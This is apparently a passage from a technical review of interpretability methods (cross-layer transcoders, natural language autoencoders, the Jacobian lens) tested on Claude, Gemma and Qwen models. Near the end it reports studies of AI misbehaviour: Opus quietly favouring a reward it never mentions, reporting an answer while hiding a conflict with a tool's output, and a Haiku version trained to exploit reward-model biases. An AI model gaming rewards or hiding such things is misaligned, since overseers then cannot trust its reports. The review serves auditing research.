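The same freedom makes CLT graphs easier to read. Ameisen and colleagues compared two graphs for the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", whose correct completion is "Denmark". The graph made with per-layer transcoders contains a seven-step path of only Copenhagen features, each activating the next. The CLT graph replaces them all with features in the first layer.

This is mostly an improvement for plain repetition. A reader no longer has to recognise seven features as the same thing. The trace is also less likely to break, since the path in a per-layer graph breaks if the dictionary lacks a feature for even one step.

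But the per-layer graph also shows Copenhagen features activating a Denmark feature, after which Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforce each other over several layers. The CLT graph doesn't show this. If the original model does the same thing, the CLT has left out part of how that model reaches the answer. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that the CLT would then be mechanistically unfaithful. The per-layer graph can't establish whether the model does it, because per-layer transcoders are also imitations of the model.

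The absence of an intermediate step from a CLT graph is only weak evidence that the model skipped it, because training rewards the CLT for leaving such steps out. When a step is present, an intervention is still needed to show that the model uses it, because a transcoder can also learn features that the model doesn't have, as Olah's did. The "Texas" step in Haiku has passed such a test. For many poems, the researchers found no features for planned words, so there was no such step to test. In some of these poems, the CLT may have merged a planned word into an earlier feature for the rhyme or the topic, so the absence of a plan in the graph doesn't show that Haiku improvised.

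### Evidence from language models

Lange and colleagues describe their evidence from real models as preliminary. They trained cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) and per-layer transcoders on GPT-2, with an average of about 12 to 15 active features per layer. In the CLT, the first layer often had more than three times as many active features as later layers. The per-layer transcoders, which they also trained jointly across layers, did not show this imbalance.

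They then made graphs for several dozen prompts with existing transcoders for Gemma 2 2B. In the CLT graphs, nearly all the contributions to the most likely next word came from features in the first two layers. With per-layer transcoders, the contributions built up steadily through the model. Some of this difference follows from how contributions are counted, because everything a CLT feature writes counts towards the layer where it reads its input. A Copenhagen feature that really does persist through seven layers would count entirely towards the first.

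The researchers' most detailed case is the MIT software licence. After "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or", Gemma predicts "sell". In the per-layer graph, one group of features promotes any form of "sell", and another responds to lists of present-tense verbs and promotes more such verbs. The verb-list features fired at the expected place in 11 of 20 new prompts containing such lists and in none of 20 control prompts. Steering against these features changed the prediction from "sell" to "selling", and had a similar effect on a licence they had made up.

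The researchers found no counterpart in the CLT graph to the verb-list features. The graph's main features connect mostly to first- and second-layer features for individual words or to features that are always on, as if Gemma had memorised the licence. The per-layer graph suggests that Gemma relies largely on general grammar and uses memory to correct the result. Since steering changes the real model's output, the verb-list direction evidently affects Gemma's choice of word form. That doesn't prove Gemma normally uses it to predict "sell", and Lange and colleagues allow that the CLT graph's memorisation account could be correct. The dictionary may also have missed a feature without any systematic pressure to skip steps.

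Later work gives mixed support. In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained CLTs on the 8-billion-parameter Qwen-3 base model and let each token's 360 active features fall in whichever layers helped most. The third layer received 13.8 of them, although early layers are easy to reconstruct, and the last layer received only 0.9. The researchers explain the high early count with Lange's argument that early features can write to all later layers with little extra penalty. But the largest share, 14.4, went to layer 16, in the hardest part of the model to reconstruct, so the CLT did not move most of its features to the start.

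Distributing features this way raised the average replacement score to 0.617, from 0.577 with a fixed number per layer. A shortcut from an early layer can also raise the score, because it shortens the path back to the prompt and passes through fewer error nodes. The gain therefore doesn't show that the graphs are more faithful.

Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, looked at the features' weights. In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, the Jacobians of a per-layer transcoder and the MLP had a similarity of only about 0.3, nearly all of it from features that closely match a single neuron. The remaining features alone reached only about 0.05.

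In two open CLTs, for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, they measured how much of each feature's output goes to later layers. The larger that share, the less the feature tended to resemble any neuron, with correlations between −0.59 and −0.93. They suggest that the cross-layer connections don't reflect what the models do. Another possible explanation is that several layers really do build up one feature together, in which case there would be no reason to expect it to match a single neuron in one of them.

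### Known units in a model that reads text

A hand-built network with 16 possible inputs makes memorisation unusually easy. *Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) comes closer to real language models with a five-layer model trained on children's stories. Only the eight most active of each MLP's 8,192 neurons can contribute on a given token, so the MLP's output is exactly a sum of eight known vectors. The neurons are also fairly easy to interpret. Descriptions written by a language model distinguished texts that activate a neuron from texts that don't with 87% accuracy, compared with 61% for an ordinary model that predicts text equally well.

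The researchers trained a transcoder and an SAE on one of these layers, giving both the same number of features as the layer has neurons and the same limit of eight active at once. For each neuron, they found the learned feature whose output direction was most similar:

| Method | Reconstruction error | Average similarity to the true output directions |
|---|---|---|
| Transcoder | 0.010 | 0.709 |
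| SAE | 0.038 | 0.465 |

The transcoder did much better, which supports using transcoders for tracing circuits. But even under near-ideal conditions, with an error of only 1% and a dictionary of exactly the right size, the average similarity was well below 1. A transcoder can therefore reproduce a layer's outputs almost perfectly without fully recovering its parts. Korznikov and colleagues did not test a CLT, but their model would be a good place to try one because researchers could check whether the CLT skips neurons known to matter.

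Shabalin and Piotrowski found something similar when they trained new MLPs to imitate one from Gemma 3 4B. A copy of the same design and size matched 72.6% of the original neurons. A copy one-eighth the size could match at most 12.5% of them but matched only 0.9%. It still accounted for about 85% of the variance in the original's output, so it had learned to produce roughly the right outputs with mostly different neurons.

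### Tests that could reveal a missing step

Lange and colleagues suggest first looking for layers where the model's neurons are clearly active but the CLT has few active features, then comparing the CLT graph with one from per-layer transcoders. Either check can suggest that a step is missing, but a disagreement between the graphs doesn't establish which one is right.

The usual intervention, suppressing a feature in the graph, would not reveal the fault in the Boolean network. Suppose *T* is suppressed in the last row of the table. If the patch covers both layers, it removes *T*'s contribution to *i* directly, and the answer falls to 0 as the graph predicts. If it covers only the first layer, it removes *e* and *g*, and the network's own second-layer neuron then outputs 0. The answer is 0 in both cases, so the intervention can't show whether there is an intermediate step.

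The useful test is to change only the suspected intermediate value. In the Boolean network, that means setting *e* to 0 and leaving the inputs unchanged. In a language model, it means preventing a later layer from reading what an earlier layer computed, while leaving the rest of the residual stream intact. The behaviour should survive if the layers add to the same feature independently, and fail if the later layer transforms an intermediate result. This test is easy in the toy network because each value has its own direction. In a large model, researchers first need to know what the intermediate value might be and where to find it. The behaviour could also fail under plain amplification if each layer depends on the one before it, as the Copenhagen features seem to.

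Testing the replacement on unfamiliar inputs may also help, but it can miss a difference in mechanism. The four simplified features happen to match the Boolean network on every input between −1 and 1, including fractions that never occur in training. But at *a* = 2, *b* = −1 and *c* = *d* = 1, the network gives 1 and the features give 0.

### Changing the penalty or the training

Lange and colleagues think the most promising repair is to measure the length of a feature's decoder separately for each layer and add up the results, so that writing to more layers increases the penalty, but they had not tested it. In an informal trial on Qwen-3, summing the lengths made little difference to how active features were spread across layers. The tanh may be part of the reason. In the last row of the table, *T* writes a vector of length √2 to the first layer and one of length 1 to the second. Adding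 these lengths inside the tanh raises its penalty only from 0.94 to 0.98. Applying the tanh to each layer separately would raise it to 1.65, the same as for two features that each write to one layer, which would remove the advantage of crossing layers.

Another proposal is to let each feature write only to a few nearby layers. This would prevent long jumps and reduce the compute needed for training. A CLT for an 80-layer model needs 3,240 decoder matrices if every feature can write to all later layers, but only about 400 if each can write to only five. The CLT could still skip steps within those five layers.

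Transcoder training can also start from the model's own neurons. In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, Shabalin and Piotrowski initialized a transcoder's encoder weights to neuron directions. After training, 92% of the features resembled a neuron on the input side, compared with 11% after the usual random initialization. Starting from neurons made the transcoder more consistent with the MLP's weights without slowing training, but it is mainly useful if neurons are good units of analysis.

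### Replacing the transcoder

Some researchers have changed the design more fundamentally. A transcoder feature can only add more or less of one fixed direction. Lindsey, Chen and colleagues, in *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*, replace features with small matrices that switch on for certain inputs and transform whatever is in the residual stream:

$$\hat{\mathbf{y}} = \sum_t s_t(\mathbf{x})\,M_t\,\mathbf{x}$$

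The number *s* works like a feature's activity and is zero when transform *t* is off. The matrix *M* determines what the transform does. The aim is to describe a general operation once instead of as many special cases, such as the "6 plus 9" feature in Haiku's arithmetic.

On a middle layer of Haiku, even the smallest of these mixtures balanced accuracy and sparsity better than transcoders trained with 1,024 times as much compute. On Anthropic's small 18L model, the mixtures' Jacobians were also substantially closer to the MLP's than the transcoders' were. A transcoder with ten active features can respond to small changes in its input along at most ten directions, while one transform can cover hundreds. As transcoders grew, their Jacobians became less accurate, while the mixtures' Jacobians stayed more stable.

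The transforms are harder to use in a graph because they don't write in a fixed direction. The graph therefore needs SAE features as nodes, with the transforms attached to the edges between them. Some transforms carry out recognisable operations, but many edges depend on transforms for common words such as "is". In one graph, a "France" feature excites a "Paris" feature through a transform that also represents France, so the transform adds little to the explanation.

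Researchers at Goodfire avoid training a substitute for the MLP and split up the model's own weights. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, write each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces:

$$W \approx \sum_c \mathbf{u}_c\,\mathbf{v}_c^{\top}$$

An extra term makes up any difference from the original matrix. Training adjusts the pieces so that only a few are needed on any given input. The model must still give nearly the same output when the others are removed, fully or partly, in whatever combination changes the output most. Removing them all at once isn't a strict enough test, because two pieces that seem unnecessary might cancel each other out, and the output would change only if one were removed without the other.

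This makes the method more likely to keep real intermediate steps. In the Boolean network, removing the weights into the second neuron changes the answer, so a decomposition that marked them as unnecessary would fail. Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, where it needed fewer active parts than transcoders for similar accuracy and split concepts less. The method also covers attention layers, which CLTs leave out. They have not yet shown that it works on a model close to Haiku's size.

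## Reading plans and intermediate steps as words

In most of the cases so far, people or language models had to infer the labels of sparse features from examples. Two methods that Anthropic published in 2026 turn activations into words without a sparse dictionary. A *natural language autoencoder* describes an activation in a few short paragraphs, and the *Jacobian lens* produces a ranked list of words. If these methods also find a planned "rabbit" or an unstated intermediate fact, these plans and steps are less likely to be artefacts of sparse dictionaries.

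### From an activation to text and back

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of the model they want to study. One copy, the verbalizer, receives a single residual-stream activation and describes it in text. The other, the reconstructor, sees only this text and tries to rebuild the activation. Training reduces the average squared error:

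$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{x}}\;\mathbb{E}_{z\sim \mathrm{AV}(\mathbf{x})}\,\|\mathbf{x} - \mathrm{AR}(z)\|^2$$

Here *z* is the text, AV is the verbalizer, AR is the reconstructor, and every activation **x** has length 1 after scaling.

An ordinary copy of the model writes nonsense when its prompt contains an activation, so training began with imitation. Claude Opus 4.5 read short passages and listed what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each one, and both the verbalizer and the reconstructor learned to match these lists to the activations. Reinforcement learning then rewarded the verbalizer more the more accurately the reconstructor rebuilt the activation, while the reconstructor kept learning from the new descriptions.

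The researchers measure success as the share of variance in the activations that the reconstructions explain. If the activations have a mean squared distance of 0.5 from their average and the reconstructions have a mean squared error of 0.15, the text accounts for 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7 of the variance. The finished autoencoders for Claude 3.5 Haiku, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6 reached 0.6 to 0.8, up from about 0.3 to 0.4 after imitation alone.

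The loss doesn't require the text to be true or even readable. In some early runs without the imitation stage, the text became garbled while the reconstructions improved. To check whether the finished versions used a private code, the researchers paraphrased the explanations, shuffled their bullet points and translated them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so most of the information is in the ordinary meaning of the words.

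Claims about planning face a subtler problem, because the verbalizer is itself a language model that can write verse. If an activation held only the information that a line about a carrot had ended in "grab it", the verbalizer might still generate "rabbit" itself. It also learned from lists of things that help to predict the next words, so it tends to write about what comes next. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concede that it could infer things the activation doesn't contain. A rhyme word in an explanation is therefore possible evidence of planning that researchers still need to test by intervention.

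### The carrot couplet in Claude Opus 4.6

The researchers gave Opus 4.6 the couplet that Lindsey and colleagues had used with Haiku, and read the activation at the newline after "grab it,". The explanation contains "rabbit" many times and also contains "habit". It also describes the text as a limerick and includes quoted lines that aren't in the prompt.

To test whether the model uses this information, they rewrote the explanation, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They ran the original and edited versions through the reconstructor and took the difference **Δ** between the two results. Then they added it at the newline, at a single layer, with a strength α:

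$$\mathbf{x} \leftarrow \mathbf{x} + \alpha\,\|\mathbf{x}\|\,\frac{\boldsymbol{\Delta}}{\|\boldsymbol{\Delta}\|}$$

At steering strengths of 0.5 and above, Opus stopped ending the line with "rabbit". The most common endings became "mouse" and "house", which appeared about equally often, as in "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". But the steering succeeded only about half the time, and some lines were odd, such as one ending "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

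This is evidence of forward planning, but it is weaker than the Haiku result for two reasons. Haiku switched to "habit", which rhymes with "grab it", but "mouse" doesn't, so the steering overrode the rhyme instead of moving Opus to another suitable candidate. Also, "like a ferocious" would suit a rabbit just as well, so the example gives little evidence of preparation for the new word.

The edit also put the word "mouse" into the explanation, so the steering might just promote that word, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge. Another of their experiments avoids this problem. They told Opus in its system prompt that even numbers earn a reward, and a user then asked for a random odd number. Opus usually gave an even one, such as 42, and never mentioned the reward. The researchers changed "rewarded" to "penalized" in the explanation at one token of the system prompt and steered with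 the difference. Opus then gave odd numbers more often than it did with random steering, although the edit did not name any number to output. The behaviour is fragile, however, and they could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

The most direct check on the original couplet finding is in their appendix, where they replaced the whole newline activation with the one rebuilt from the "mouse" text, rather than adding a difference. This consistently produced "mouse" in Claude 3.5 Haiku but did nothing in Opus 4.6. So a method without sparse features also found that the newline controls the last word in Haiku, the model where a CLT first revealed the plan. The two findings aren't fully independent, because the researchers chose the layer in Haiku from the earlier work. For Opus, they suggest that the plan may matter most at a different layer or may be spread over several tokens.

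### Explanations with invented details

An invented detail in an explanation is called a *confabulation*. In one example, the model read a text about Korean historical records, and the explanation named a chronicle, *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, that the text doesn't mention. Confabulations are typically wrong but close to the subject. Claims about a text's theme are more often true than claims about names or quotations, and claims that recur at neighbouring tokens are more often true than those that appear once. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, therefore advises reading the explanations for themes and confirming them by other methods.

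The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, and a deletion experiment suggests why. Removing a true claim from an explanation damaged the reconstruction more than removing a false one, but removing a false claim related to the text did more damage than removing an unrelated false one. False claims related to the text evidently give the reconstructor some useful information, so the reward does little to discourage them. All these checks compare claims with the text that the model read, so they can't test claims about what the model intends.

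Attribution graphs provided an outside check in one case from the pre-release audit of Opus 4.6. A user asked the model to solve a simple arithmetic problem with a code tool. The correct answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. Opus reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The explanations suggested that it had worked out 491 before using the tool and then attended back to that result.

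An attribution graph that the researchers built from SAE features supported this account. Features for numbers ending in 91 were already active on the original question. At the final answer, the model attended to these features and to an "ends in 92" feature on the tool's output, but it attended more strongly to the 91 features, which represented the result it had worked out earlier.

The explanations also mentioned deception, but only at the token where Opus gave the answer. The researchers took this to mean that the model registered the discrepancy, not that it had planned to deceive. The steps they report from the graph concern only the numbers, so they don't test this interpretation.

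### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens needs no training. It builds on the *logit lens*, an older method that compares an activation from the middle of a model with the output vectors for each token, as if the activation came from the last layer. This works fairly well in late layers but often produces gibberish earlier, because a model represents things differently at different depths. Gurnee and colleagues correct for this by measuring how a small change at layer ℓ carries through to the last layer. They average this effect over 1,000 prompts, over positions *t* in each prompt, and over every position *t*′ from there on:

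$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{\text{prompt},\,t,\,t'\ge t}\left[\frac{\partial \mathbf{x}_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial \mathbf{x}_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

The result is one matrix per layer. To read an activation, they multiply it by this matrix and then apply the model's usual last steps, normalisation and comparison with the output vectors, which make up the rows of *W*:

$$\mathrm{lens}(\mathbf{x}_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\left(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell\,\mathbf{x}_\ell)\right)$$

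The highest-scoring tokens are the words that the activation generally disposes the model to write, now or later.

Averaging over prompts shrinks effects that depend on one particular prompt. Suppose a small push along some direction raises the score of "spider" by 0.5 in every prompt, but raises the score of "8" by 2 in only one prompt out of 1,000, which asks about legs. The averages are 0.5 and 0.002, so the lens reads the direction as "spider". A Jacobian computed only on the prompt about legs would have ranked the answer, "8", above the intermediate step, "spider".

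This is why the lens suits two-step questions. One of the test prompts is "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". In Claude Sonnet 4.5, "spider" ranks highly in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer.

*J-Space* (2026), an independent explainer, reproduces this reading in Google's open Gemma 3 4B with a similar prompt. "Spiders" appears at layer 21 of 34 and ranks first from layer 22 to 24. With the logit lens, "spider" and "legs" appear only after layer 26. The author did not try to change the answer. Neuronpedia has published lenses for dozens of open models, so others could try this.

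### Swapping the hidden step

To test whether the model uses a concept that appears in the lens, Gurnee and colleagues exchange two concepts inside the model. Each token has its own direction at each layer, the direction that the lens reads as that token. For "spider" and "ant", they put the two directions into a matrix *V*, calculate how much of each the activation contains, and swap the amounts:

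$$\mathbf{c} = V^{+}\mathbf{x}, \qquad \mathbf{x} \leftarrow \mathbf{x} + V\,(\sigma(\mathbf{c}) - \mathbf{c})$$

The intervention swaps the amounts of "spider" and "ant" in the activation and leaves everything else the same. For example, if the activation contains 5 of "spider" and 1 of "ant", it contains 1 of "spider" and 5 of "ant" after the swap. Sonnet's answer changes from 8 to 6.

The researchers repeated this on 50 two-step questions, each time swapping in a random concept of the same kind. The model's top answer changed to fit the new concept in 54% of trials with Haiku 4.5 and 70% with both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. These rates give an estimate of how often such a step controls the answer, which the five swaps in the Dallas prompt could not provide. They apply only to questions whose hidden step the researchers knew in advance and could name with one token.

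The model seems to use the hidden step, "spider", before it has the answer, "8", because swapping the animal took effect about 17% earlier in the model than swapping the answer. If the "spider" direction had worked because it already contained some of the answer, both swaps should have taken effect at the same depth.

Gurnee and colleagues also tested how much of a hidden step the lens captures. For 90 questions, they found the step without the lens, by averaging activations over prompts that imply the same thing and subtracting the average for other steps. They split the resulting vector into a part that 25 lens directions can reproduce and a remainder. The lens part contains only about 10% to 15% of the variance, yet it has most of the effect:

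| What the researchers swapped | Answers that changed to match |
|---|---|
| The lens directions for the two concepts | 60% |
| The lens part of the vector | 61% |
| The remainder | 28% |
| The remainder, with the lens part held at its normal values | 6% |

Explained variance can therefore be a misleading measure of a dictionary's quality. A small part of an activation can determine the answer, and a good reconstruction could still miss it. Natural language autoencoders could miss it too, since they leave 20% to 40% of the variance unexplained.

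Success also varied by type of concept. Swapping one country for another changed the answers to questions about capitals, languages and other facts in 42 of 48 trials, but swapping number words never worked at normal strength. The researchers can't tell whether the model handles small numbers in some other way or represents them in directions that the lens doesn't match.

### A planned rhyme and a three-step sum

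Gurnee and colleagues found a planned rhyme in Sonnet 4.5. After "The soldier marched into the night," the lens shows "fight" at the start of the second line, and Sonnet writes "Prepared to face the coming fight". When they replaced "fight" with "light", the line ended in "morning light".

Both words rhyme with "night", so the model must have used more than a stored sound. Maar and colleagues had found only limited evidence of this in open models. The word before the rhyme also changed, which is evidence of backward planning because "morning" suits "light" better than "coming" does.

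The preparation in this example is short, however. Anthropic's public summary, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), claims that "the whole line changes", but the paper reports a change only in the last two words. The researchers also made the swap at every position, so the result doesn't show that the model relied on the word it held at the start of the line. It could have formed the plan again just before "coming".

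The order of intermediate steps is clearer in arithmetic. For "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", the lens shows 21, 42 and 49 in successively later layers of Opus 4.5. Changing each value had an effect at about the depth where the lens first shows that value.

The researchers also built an attribution graph for this sum in Sonnet 4.5, using lens directions instead of sparse features. It contains a "doubled" node that feeds into 42. Replacing "doubled" with "tripled" changed the answer to 70, which is 21 × 3 + 7. Replacing 42 with 63 also led to 70, while replacing 21 with 63 led to 133, which is 63 × 2 + 7. The effect of 63 depended on which step it replaced, so the later steps operate on the substituted value.

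But most of the influence in this graph flows through remainder nodes, which, like error nodes, have no names. The graph barely shows the first addition. Swapping the 4 or the 17 had essentially no effect on the answer, although Sonnet must use both. The operand features in Haiku's arithmetic show the kind of detail this graph leaves out.

### What the lens misses

The lens's clearest gap is in the line-breaking task. When Sonnet continues a passage with lines of limited width, it breaks them in about the right place, but no numbers appear in the lens. Swapping counts in the forties for counts in the sixties doesn't move the break. When the researchers asked Sonnet how long a line was, numbers did appear, and the same swap changed the answer from 46 to 65. They found this pattern across 11 passages. A researcher using only the lens would have missed the curved representation of line length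 that sparse features helped uncover in Haiku.

The lens can also show only single tokens, so "blackmail" appears as the fragment "black", and a plan that needs a phrase can't be shown. An extension based on about 12,700 common words handles longer words, but it sometimes shows the answer without the intermediate step. In roughly the first third of a model's layers, the lens output is mostly noise, either because those layers contain nothing that words could express or because the average Jacobian fits them badly. Even in later layers, the researchers sometimes can't make sense of the top words.

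*External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) contains responses from outside researchers whom Anthropic invited to comment. Two cognitive neuroscientists consider the averaging central to the method and accept that the lens reveals hidden intermediate values. They doubt the estimate that about 25 concepts are active at once, because several words may describe one thing. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind independently replicated some of the findings in an open-weight model.

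Later tests with word lists supported these claims. After the model had read only "shark", its lens output already included "whale", "fish" and "submarine". When the words in the list were unrelated, the lens output contained only about six of the words the model had read at any point.

If one animal brings up other animals, one rhyme may bring up other rhymes, so a word read as a plan at a newline may represent several candidate rhymes.

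### Where the methods disagree

Researchers trained a version of Haiku to exploit supposed biases in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. Its SAE had features for separate habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but none for the motive behind them. That motive sometimes appeared in the autoencoder's written explanations, and the lens showed "reward" and "bias" even on unrelated questions. According to Anthropic, automated auditors identified the motive in 12% to 15% of attempts with the autoencoder and in less than 3% without it. An autoencoder trained on a later layer missed the motive.

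Gurnee and colleagues compared all three tools on 18 claims about six conversations with Opus 4.6. An automated investigator did about as well with the lens as with the autoencoder on four of the conversations, including the one with the carrot couplet. This is encouraging but partly circular, because the correct answers came from the autoencoder study. If the autoencoder's explanations had contained a false claim, the investigator would have lost points for not finding it with the lens.

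A case in which the autoencoder and the lens disagreed shows the difficulty. An early version of Opus 4.6 answered an English message in Russian. The autoencoder's explanations described the user as Russian from the start of the message, before the word "vodka" appeared, but the lens showed no Russian words at those early tokens. Changing "vodka" to "champagne" still produced a Russian reply, and the researchers later found faulty training data that paired translated English prompts with replies in the original language. Both findings suggest that something other than "vodka" led the model to Russian, but neither shows that the information was already present at the first tokens. The verbalizer may have invented it, or the lens may have missed it. A more direct test would be to steer those tokens with an explanation edited to describe an English speaker.
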